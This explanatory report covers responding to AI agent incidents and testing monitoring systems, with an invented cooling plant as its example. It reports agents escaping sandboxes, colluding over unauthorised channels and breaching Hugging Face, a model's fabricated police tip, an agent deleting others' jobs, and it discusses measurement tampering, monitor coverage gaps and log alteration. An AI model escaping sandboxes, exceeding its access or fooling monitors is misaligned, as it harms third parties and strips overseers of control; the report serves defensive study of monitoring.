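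Even where OpenAI can intervene, stopping the conversation doesn't reverse an action the agent has already finished. An alert that OpenAI has registered a block doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped. OpenAI therefore tells customers to check their own records, compare the agent's actions with the intended work, and review any changes it made. It also advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions.

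### Restarting after a stop

In its largest stops, OpenAI paused whole classes of work. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it paused every frontier-model run in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. The company wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research.

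After the September breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened containment, Diario TI reports. According to The Insider, training restarted on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The alert concerned one run, but it had exposed a weakness that other runs might share, which is a good reason to stop more than the run that triggered the alarm.

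A restart is risky if the incident has damaged the safeguards. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, US agencies recommend that operators verify the monitors, logging, lists of permitted network destinations and shutdown mechanisms before restarting. They also want senior leaders to be satisfied with the level of risk. For the cooling plant, the checks might include switching the standby pump on and off, sending a test command that the valve rule should block, and confirming that the fallback controller can still take over.

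### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act legally requires parts of this work for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 72 requires the provider (roughly, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release, following a written plan.

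Article 73 covers serious incidents. These include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limits run from the time it becomes aware of the incident:

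| Incident | Latest time to report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule can conflict with engineers' wish to fix a dangerous fault at once. Saving an exact copy of the faulty system before changing it would help them fix the fault and preserve the evidence.

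An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Articles 72 and 73 apply to high-risk systems, so they will have little practical effect before those dates.

The cooling plant might qualify, because the listed uses include safety components of critical digital infrastructure, and the Act's introduction gives fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example. An agent that keeps the servers from overheating seems fairly similar, but a court or regulator could decide that it only saves energy. If the air reached 31 °C before the fallback controller took over, but nothing broke, there would probably be no serious incident to report.

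### The voluntary US practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. Their document uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) because an executive order directs US agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The practices are mainly for developers but can also apply to companies that deploy agents.

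The agencies define an SI control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. The agencies' examples include unauthorised use of physical actuators, so closing the plant's main valve against the rules could count. They also define a near-miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

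The ten practices fall into five stages:

- *Prepare.* Give agents only the access they need, route their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and expect them to find misconfigurations. Score the severity of incidents and run drills.
- *Detect.* Define each agent's permitted scope, and place canaries (decoys that nobody should touch) where an agent could reach them only by exceeding it.
- *Respond.* Set shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working. Preserve the model weights and environments that investigators need.
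- *Recover.* Check the safeguards before restarting any agent.
- *Report.* Meet legal duties, including any cybersecurity reports due to CISA, and voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. Tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

Because of how "uninstructed" is defined, the operator needs to know the cause of an incident before classifying it. If the plant's agent sent data to an outside address without instruction, this could be a control incident, but if an intruder had planted an instruction to do so, the agencies would treat the action as instructed. National Law Review notes that the same applies to a model with an intentional backdoor. As in the ROME case, the network log alone wouldn't show the cause, so the operator couldn't tell from it which report to make.

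A co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, criticises this boundary in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. By his account, four AI laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and about half affected an outside party. None of those victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so the document wasn't mainly written for them. He also objects that the monitoring layers the document names leave out identity records, such as logs showing which account used which permission. His company sells services in this area, but the gap is real, because a victim usually can't see the agent's reasoning or tool calls and has to rely on its own access logs.

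The article also reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that Anthropic acknowledged a fabricated tip from one of its models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. The outer limits in Article 73 run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so under a similar rule those 72 days wouldn't count. Such deadlines can therefore speed up disclosure without making anyone look harder for incidents.

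NIST also plans to revise its general guidance on incident response. MeriTalk reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other harmful actions. The second part, if NIST writes it, could cover many of the cases outside the definition of a control incident.

### The privacy cost of retained records

Evidence for an investigation also records people's work and often includes their personal data. The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. At 10,000 sessions a day, the cooling plant would hold logs from about 1.8 million sessions after six months, only about 180 of them abnormal.

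Deleting the records sooner protects those people but can destroy evidence that nobody yet knows is important. If Anthropic had deleted its records after 30 days, it would have erased all evidence of the false police tip before discovering the tip.

The operator can keep some records longer than others. The plant could keep its tool-call logs for six months, which would take up under 200 gigabytes, and delete the full text of most sessions after 90 days. After an alarm, it would keep the records of the affected session, and of any other session that used the same credentials, until the investigation ended. Few people should have access to the text, and the system should record each time someone reads it. The plant would still lose the text from any incident that took more than 90 days to discover, such as the May 2026 breach by Google's Gemini, which Google took roughly four months to confirm.

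OpenAI's alerts to customers who choose zero data retention may omit even the category of the concern, and the company warns that its alerts don't provide a complete audit history. Such a customer would know that the monitor had flagged something, but would have to work out what from its own records.

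## Testing a monitoring system and finding its gaps

A day without alarms at the cooling plant can mean either that every session was normal or that the monitor missed an abnormal one. The dashboard looks the same in both cases, so the operator has to test the monitoring before relying on it, and again after any significant change to the agent or the plant.

### Four measures

In June 2026, Google DeepMind proposed judging the monitoring of its own AI agents by coverage, detection and response time, according to Diario TI (2026). An operator should also count false alarms, because a monitor that immediately flagged every session would score perfectly on those three measures.

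| Measure | How to calculate it | Invented result for the cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Activity that at least one monitor examined, divided by all activity | 9,000 of 10,000 sessions |
| Detection rate by severity | Abnormal sessions flagged, divided by abnormal sessions examined, for each level of harm | 88 of 90 minor staged faults; 2 of 10 serious ones |
| False alarms per reviewer per day | False alarms in a day, divided by the people who check them | 100 alarms among four engineers, or 25 each |
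| Time from event to alert | From the first abnormal action until a person or an automatic safeguard receives the alert | Two minutes for nine faults, three days for a tenth |

Low coverage limits even a good detector. A monitor that detects 99% of the abnormal sessions it examines, but examines only 90% of all sessions, detects about 89% of abnormal sessions overall. This assumes that abnormal sessions are equally common among those it doesn't examine. They may be more common there, since operators often connect new or experimental work to the monitor last.

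The plant's monitor flagged 90 of the 100 staged faults but missed eight of the ten serious ones, which a single detection rate of 90% would not show.

Checking 25 false alarms in a day, at 15 minutes each, takes an engineer more than six hours. Diario TI reports that OpenAI sends round-the-clock alerts only for frontier training because false alarms make them impractical for its other workloads.

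The most informative figure for planning is the share of the plant's alerts that arrived after the deadline, which is one in ten. The average time to an alert, over seven hours, and the median, two minutes, are not much use. All these figures leave out events that nobody has discovered yet. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), in the US Congress, notes that the earliest known break-in by the company's own models happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic (2026) has since disclosed an earlier one, from January, that it didn't find until August.

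### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It intended each agent to work in a sandbox, without internet access or contact with agents on other tasks. The agents got around these restrictions, exchanged information through an unauthorised channel, and searched other companies' systems for solutions. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

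OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) identifies very hard tasks as one cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its reasoning monitors were not active on these evaluations. The company had concentrated on monitoring its internal coding agents and covered research workloads less thoroughly. The monitors did not cover the agents that caused the incident, so their detection rate made no difference.

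A conventional security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI's systems on 19 July, 11 days after the agents reached the internet and eight days after the breach of Hugging Face began. Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July.

Poor coverage was the main failure of monitoring, but people also underestimated what some working sensors had detected. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation but advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that the agents had controlled an internal service. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed two days later.

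### What a coverage figure counts

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much coverage can vary within one company. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the 186-page document, lists the rates at which Anthropic's offline monitors sampled internal traffic:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
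| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The 0.2% rate therefore applied to one class of traffic, not all of Anthropic's monitoring. But according to both ai.rud.is and Diario TI, that class included the incidents from cybersecurity evaluations.

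If an operator reviews a random 0.2% of sessions, the chance of seeing at least one of ten incidents is

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰ ≈ 2%.

It would take 347 incidents to give the operator an even chance of seeing at least one. If the monitor flags only half of the incidents it sees, the chance of catching any of the ten incidents falls to about 1%.

This calculation treats each incident as a single item, but a sampling rate, like a false-alarm rate, is hard to interpret without its unit. If the operator samples individual calls instead, the monitor has an 86% chance of examining at least one call from a 1,000-call session, although that call may look harmless. Anthropic's categories refer to outputs and tool calls, so its chance of sampling part of a long incident may have been much higher than 2%.

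The table is also partly out of date. Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had expanded offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models.

Some activity may leave no record to sample. The blog describes an Anthropic employee whose use of AI was neither logged nor covered by the offline monitors. The employee's agent started other agents, one of which deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

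In March 2026, OpenAI said that under 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside its monitoring. But according to Diario TI, an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, published in October, found that roughly 10% of the coding traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed from May to July.

The two figures cover different months, so both could be correct. They may also measure different things, because a company can connect a session to a monitor without the monitor examining all of it. To find out what the monitor examined, an operator should compare the number of verdicts it gave with an independent count of the work. If the cooling plant's billing records show 10,000 sessions and the monitor's log contains verdicts on 9,000, coverage is at most 90%, even if the settings show every session as monitored. Coverage could be lower if some verdicts apply to only part of a session.

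OpenAI's newer claims need the same check. Diario TI reports that, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment that has tools. This policy would have covered the ExploitGym runs if they had used such a model, but it doesn't show how much of the traffic receives a verdict.

### Five tests

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
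|---|---|---|
| Replay a recorded incident | The current monitor can recognise that incident | Whether it would recognise a different one |
| Insert artificial cases | Roughly what share of similar cases the monitor detects | Whether real cases resemble them |
| Inject sensor faults | The monitor handles a particular missing or false reading | Faults that nobody tried |
| Run a timed drill | People and safeguards can meet the deadline | How they would cope with a larger or stranger event |
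| Audit unflagged sessions | An upper limit on how many abnormal sessions the monitor misses | Very rare cases, and cases the auditors don't recognise |

### Replaying known incidents

OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident with its current monitors running. Diario TI reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their closed environment and over 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

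The replay is good evidence that the monitors can recognise this incident, but much weaker evidence that they would recognise the next one. OpenAI ran the test itself, and nobody has published an independent validation. The company also knew what the monitors needed to find. During its investigation, it used hindsight to help its monitors find more cases of the types of behaviour involved. If the replay used the improved monitors, it partly measured how well engineers had fitted them to a known case.

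The 30-minute figure also depends on when the clock started in the replay. According to the technical report, agents reached the public internet on 8 July, and one gained control of the machine hosting its sandbox on 9 July. The breach began on 11 July, so an alert a little over 30 hours earlier would have come on 9 or 10 July. The clock therefore probably started with the sandbox escape on 9 July, after agents already had some unauthorised internet access.

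Even so, 30 hours would have been plenty of time to stop the evaluation. It is less certain that responders would have stopped it, since they let an ExploitGym run continue after the alert on 27 June, and a replay doesn't test how people respond to alerts.

Anthropic ran a similar test on three of its own incidents. In each, a Claude model doing a cybersecurity exercise reached the internet because of a misconfiguration and gained access to real third-party systems.

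| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Classifier that approves or denies each action | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% of actions | Would have denied 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Would probably have missed it | Would have flagged it | Would have flagged it |

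These results are more informative than a single success because they include failures. The offline monitor would have detected two of the three incidents, but probably not the one involving Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most concerning. This probable miss is a practical reason to report detection by severity.

The cybersecurity classifiers got a perfect result by triggering on the opening instructions, which described a hacking exercise, so they would probably also have blocked a harmless run of the same exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged over 40% of turns in each transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag too much. A replay has to include normal sessions of the same kind, because a test made up only of incidents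 can't measure false alarms.

Anthropic also reports that its newer live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. Anthropic built these monitors recently to detect sandbox escapes, so this result has the same weakness as OpenAI's replay.

### Artificial cases, sensor faults and drills

Recorded incidents are scarce, so operators also need to test monitors on invented ones. Diario TI reports that OpenAI uses simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but gives no detection rates. OpenAI found that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model detected significantly more cases than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna. It says this is partly because it had optimised the monitor's instructions for Sol. A fair comparison would tune the instructions for each model separately, then test all three on cases not used for tuning.

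Small tests can give false confidence. Suppose the plant's monitor detects all ten serious faults in a new test. A monitor with a true detection rate of only 74% would do that about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95% would take 59 detections out of 59 faults.

The point where the artificial case enters the system also determines which parts get tested. Pasting a transcript directly into the detector tests only the detector. Running a test agent that deliberately breaks a harmless rule also checks whether the telemetry arrives, the monitor is switched on, and the alert reaches anyone. A test like this on the ExploitGym evaluations would have exposed the missing coverage, however accurate the monitors were. OpenAI's technical report describes plans to add automated probers that regularly check whether the company's controls work.

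Regular probes can also catch a monitor that has stopped recording. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters could not block anything in traffic from contractors who supply human feedback. The setting responsible also turned off the record of what the filters had flagged, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so anyone checking that record would have seen no flags. A daily test message designed to trigger the filter would have revealed the problem on the first day.

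About 50,000 people had access through this route and exchanged roughly 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could have another model search them afterwards. That model flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. All but 62 of those came from deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in the 62, ai.rud.is reports.

For physical sensors, the equivalent test is to make a reading wrong on purpose. In the cooling plant, an engineer could try three faults on the standby pump's speed sensor:

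- *Disconnect it.* After three seconds, the monitor should block any command to close the main valve.
- *Freeze it at 98% of normal speed, then stop the pump.* The valve rule will allow the command, so the test shows whether a second signal, such as the pump's power draw, reveals the fault.
- *Make it read five percentage points too high.* A pump at 78% of normal speed now appears to be at 83%, just above the 80% threshold.

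The engineer should run these tests on a digital twin, or with the main valve locked open, because each one disables a safeguard. The engineer should also disconnect the machine that collects all the readings, to test how the monitor handles a fault that the sensors share.

A timed drill tests the staff as well as the monitoring software. The organiser stages an abnormal event and records when it begins, when the alert arrives, when someone opens it, when they decide what to do, and when their response takes effect. Some drills should come without warning and at night, because a drill that staff expect measures their best performance. If staff meet the deadline in 20 unannounced drills in a row, the true rate of missed deadlines could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

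Drills should also include ambiguous alerts. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders investigated the alert and found the right evaluation, but mistakenly let it continue. A drill with an obvious emergency wouldn't have tested that judgement. OpenAI has since begun writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

### Auditing the sessions nobody flagged

Replays, artificial cases, sensor faults and drills rely on problems that someone already knows about or can imagine. To look for others, an operator can have people closely examine a random sample of the sessions that the monitor passed as normal.

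Suppose the cooling plant's engineers audit 3,000 unflagged sessions and find nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all unflagged sessions is abnormal, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.1%.

If a random sample contains no abnormal sessions, the 95% upper bound on their rate is approximately 3 divided by the sample size. For a sample of 3,000, the bound is 0.1%, and at 10,000 sessions a day, that rate would mean about ten missed cases every day. The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.1% or more, a sample of this size would contain at least one abnormal session at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%.

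This is a weak guarantee for a plant that expects only one abnormal session a day. If the monitor catches one real case a day and could be missing ten, its detection rate could be as low as 1 in 11, or 9%. Showing that it misses fewer than one a day would require auditing about 30,000 sessions and finding no missed cases. At 15 minutes per session, that is 7,500 hours of work.

Auditors can also miss abnormal sessions. If they recognise only 80% of the abnormal sessions they read, the upper limit from 3,000 clean sessions rises from 0.1% to about 0.125%. Even if they recognise all of them, finding one abnormal session in the 3,000 raises the upper limit to about 0.16%, or 16 a day, although the best single estimate is about three a day.

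An operator can get more from the same effort by auditing the sessions where a miss would do the most harm. Suppose 200 of the plant's daily sessions close a valve or send data outside the company. If the engineers audit 3,000 of these over several weeks and find no misses, they can put an upper limit on misses in this group of about 0.2 a day, or one every five days. This audit doesn't cover the other 9,800 daily sessions, so they should also audit a smaller random sample of those.

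OpenAI continuously runs this kind of audit on a random 5% sample of unflagged activity, with a model as the first reviewer. The model can review far more sessions than people could, but it can also miss problems, so a clean result doesn't prove that the sample had none.

A random sample represents only the list the operator drew it from. When Anthropic first searched for incidents in July, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that belonged on the list, including one that contained the January incident, so no audit of the original list could have found that incident. Anthropic discovered the omission while gathering transcripts for METR.

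Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring about the larger set of transcripts, but four known incidents are a small test of the search itself, because a search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

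## Whether the monitors themselves can be trusted

An audit of unflagged sessions depends on accurate records. If sensor data is misleading or someone has altered a log, the auditors can mistake an abnormal session for a normal one, just as the monitor did. Monitors themselves also have faults, which they may share with each other or with the agent they watch.

### When the readings look right and the world is wrong

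Accurate sensor readings can still be misleading. Suppose the cooling plant's developers had trained its agent by rewarding it for saving electricity while keeping a thermometer near the door at 24 °C. The agent might then have learned to send most of the cool air toward the door. The thermometer would be accurate and the log complete, but the servers at the far end of the hall would overheat.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), take this problem to its limit with a thought experiment. The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The argument has five premises:

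1. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.
2. The system contains a predictor, a trained model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show.
3. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage people would rate as good.
4. Many sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage.
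5. Some sequences produce good footage even though the diamond is gone, for example because a fake has replaced it.

The search ranks plans by how their footage looks, so a plan that loses the diamond but produces convincing footage can score as well as one that keeps it safe. The search may therefore select a plan that loses the diamond, even if the AI doesn't want to deceive anyone.

Premise 4 would not hold if the owner refused to run any plan that people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would avoid the risk, but they worry that incomprehensible plans will be very effective and that someone will use them for that reason. The operator of a cooling plant can probably restrict the agent to commands that engineers understand, though this would waste some electricity.

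The obvious reply to premise 5 is to install more sensors. Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to set up many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because extra sensors may stop helping against a sufficiently sophisticated system and ARC wants methods that work even in the worst case. They also consider it dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

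A second sensor can help an operator even without a worst-case guarantee. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) explains why by distinguishing the true value of each variable from its reading. In a measurement anomaly, only the reading changes, and everything downstream continues as before. In a mechanistic anomaly, the process that produces the true value changes, and the effects can spread to whatever depends on it. If the plant's pump sensor drops to zero while the flow and water temperature stay normal, the sensor is probably at fault. If the flow falls and the water warms up, the pump has probably stopped.

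The same comparison can expose a reading that looks too good. For example, a door thermometer reading of 24 °C doesn't fit with rising server chip temperatures. But the operator needs a correct map of which variables affect which. The paper also models anomalies as random events, whereas training that rewards good readings favours whatever keeps all the rewarded readings normal at once.

The operator should therefore keep some sensors out of the reward. If the developers never used the chip temperatures to train or select the agent, its training didn't favour behaviour that makes those temperatures look good. The protection weakens if engineers repeatedly discard versions of the agent that trigger these sensors. It also doesn't cover an agent that works out what the operator is measuring.

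### Asking the model what it predicted

Christiano and colleagues want to get the missing information from the predictor. To predict that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must in some form represent the theft. They therefore consider adding a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can supply correct answers for simple cases, and they hope the reporter will also answer honestly in cases that people can't follow.

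Training could produce a reporter that is either a direct translator, which uses the predictor's internal state to find out where the diamond is, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from watching the footage. In simple cases people draw the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers and the training data can't favour the direct translator. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes. When the footage would fool a person into thinking the diamond is safe, the human simulator reports that it is safe.

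An activation probe on a real agent has a similar ambiguity. If engineers label past sessions as normal or abnormal, the probe may learn to detect either abnormal behaviour or behaviour that the engineers would label abnormal. These differ only in the sessions that the engineers would get wrong, so a good score on data they labelled can't show which one the probe has learned.

### Experiments on measurement tampering

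Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, based a test for real models on the vault. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. The researchers built four sets of text examples, each with a question that has a true answer and several measurements that usually agree with it.

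| Task | Question | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there after a short program has run? | Three properties of the vault: greatest shine, greatest hardness, and its printed description | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Will an AI in a story reach its profit target? | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone, and in the transactions | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
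| Text properties | Does a text meet a stated condition? | Three features of a rewritten version of the text | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Does a program do what its description requires? | Results of 5 to 10 tests | No method clearly beat the simplest baselines |

The last task is the closest to everyday engineering. In one example, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, so every measurement is positive even though the function is wrong.

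Each set has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, in which they sometimes don't. The detector never receives the true answers for the untrusted part. This imitates the situation of a developer who understands an AI's early, simple behaviour but not what it does after further training. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. To estimate the highest achievable score, the researchers trained the same models on the true answers.

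Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, expecting that it would have to work out what had happened to do so. They then trained probes on the model's activations. The most successful approach on the generated stories was to look for evidence of tampering. They trained a probe to recognise cases in which the measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering, then applied it to cases in which all the measurements agree.

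This should work when many tampering attempts fool only some of the measurements, because the detector learns from those partial failures. Suppose each attempt has an independent 50% chance of fooling each of three measurements. On average, 1 attempt in 8 will fool all three and 6 in 8 will leave a mixture of correct and false readings, which gives the detector six partial failures for every success. More competent tampering leaves less of this evidence. If the chance is 90% per measurement, about 73% of attempts fool all three and only 27% leave a mixture.

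The paper is inconsistent about how well the best methods did. According to its discussion, they almost matched the ceiling on the diamond and story tasks, but according to its results section, no method came close on either. The paper is clearer about the weaknesses of its test. The researchers constructed the discrepancies instead of training an AI to tamper, and they put no pressure on any system to avoid detection. The text and function tasks also have no cases where a failed attempt leaves strong evidence behind, which may be why the methods did worse there.

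Later work has mostly pursued a more general idea from ARC called mechanistic anomaly detection. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes the aim as detecting when a model produces an output through an unusual internal process, without needing to fully understand that process. Researchers can then examine flagged outputs with more detailed methods. Most existing detectors look for unusual patterns in the model's activations, but research has shown that these patterns can be deliberately obscured. The paper therefore uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output.

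These methods may eventually help a developer who has full access to a model. They are of little use to the operator of a cooling plant, who would do better to buy a few more thermometers of different kinds, placed where the agent's reward doesn't depend on them.

### Protecting records from later changes

An accurate sensor doesn't help an investigator if someone changes its readings afterwards. In *SoK*, a survey of security risks in AI agents, Dehghantanha (2026) raises this as a question of accountability, asking whether someone who reviews an agent's actions later can trust the logs. The survey also defines a trusted computing base, the components whose compromise would undermine the whole system's security. Its list covers the model's weights and instructions, the software that executes tool calls, the store of passwords and keys, and the agent's private document index. An operator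 who relies on logs should add the logging system to that list.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing one character of the text produces an unrelated code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

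*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ followed by entry *i*).

Here are three entries from the plant's log, with invented codes of four characters. (A common real hash function, SHA-256, gives 64.)

| Entry | Record | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:58, script started | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:03:00, main valve closed | 7c1e | b84a |
| 3 | 14:03:31, main valve reopened | b84a | 29f6 |

Suppose someone later changes the second entry to show that the valve closed at 14:03:20, so that the water appears to have stopped for 11 seconds instead of 31. The code for that entry becomes, say, 51d0, which no longer matches the b84a stored in the third entry. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

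The chain isn't enough by itself, because a person who can rewrite the entire log can also recalculate every code in it. The operator must also save the latest code somewhere that this person can't change. If the plant sends it to a separate machine once a minute, changing any entry older than a minute will produce a code that doesn't match the saved one. About seven sessions start in each unprotected minute. Sending every code immediately would close most of that gap.

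A hash chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the system recorded them. If the agent's script changed a file without causing a log entry, the chain will be intact but the event will be missing. The chain will also be intact if the system recorded a false reading.

### Showing which software ran

An operator also needs to know that the monitor on the machine is the one that engineers approved. Hardware attestation can provide evidence of this. It usually works as follows:

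1. As the computer starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it, and a security chip stores the results.
2. A separate server sends the computer a new random number.
3. The chip signs the stored hashes and the random number with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

The random number stops an old report from passing as a new one. The operator still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A report of what the computer loaded also doesn't rule out later changes to the running program.

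Attestation shows which software ran, but not whether it was adequate. If engineers approved a monitor with the pump threshold at 60% of normal speed instead of 80%, the check will still pass with the wrong threshold in place. If the hashes cover the program but leave out its settings, a monitor with every alert turned off will also pass. This could matter in practice, since a setting disabled Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for its contractors.

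Only tests can show whether a monitor is adequate, but a signature can at least tie those tests to the right version. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a machine-readable certificate that links a specific version of an agent to its test results. An operator could use the same arrangement for a monitor. But a certificate doesn't cover anything the tests missed. In the paper's pilot study, the proposed method of generating test scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for a common alternative. A valid certificate based on those scenarios would still leave more than half of the requirements untested.

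### Monitors that fail together

Operators often add a second monitor because the first one misses things. If each misses 10% of abnormal sessions and their misses are independent, both miss

10% × 10% = 1%.

Now suppose that a fifth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, such as a broken network link that feeds both. The shared cause makes both monitors miss 2% of abnormal sessions. Each also misses another 8% for separate reasons, and these misses coincide in 8% × 8% = 0.64% of sessions. Together, both monitors miss

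2% + 0.64% ≈ 2.6%,

over two and a half times as many as independence would suggest. Adding more monitors with the same weakness hardly helps:

| Number of monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

Adding more monitors cannot bring the last column below 2%. After the second monitor, the operator gains more by finding and removing the shared cause than by adding a third.

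Language models from the same family are likely to share many causes of failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical results on combining several judgements assume independent errors, but agents built on language models often share training data and fail in correlated ways. The paper suggests using different models, prompts or architectures to make the errors more diverse.

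The problem is worse when the monitor shares a weakness with the agent. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of staged faults. In real use, a fifth of the agent's failures come from a misunderstanding that the monitor shares, such as both models misreading the same line of a valve manual. If the monitor misses all of those failures and 10% of the others, its miss rate is

20% + 80% × 10% = 28%.

The tests wouldn't reveal this unless the staged faults included the same misunderstanding, which is unlikely if nobody has noticed it.

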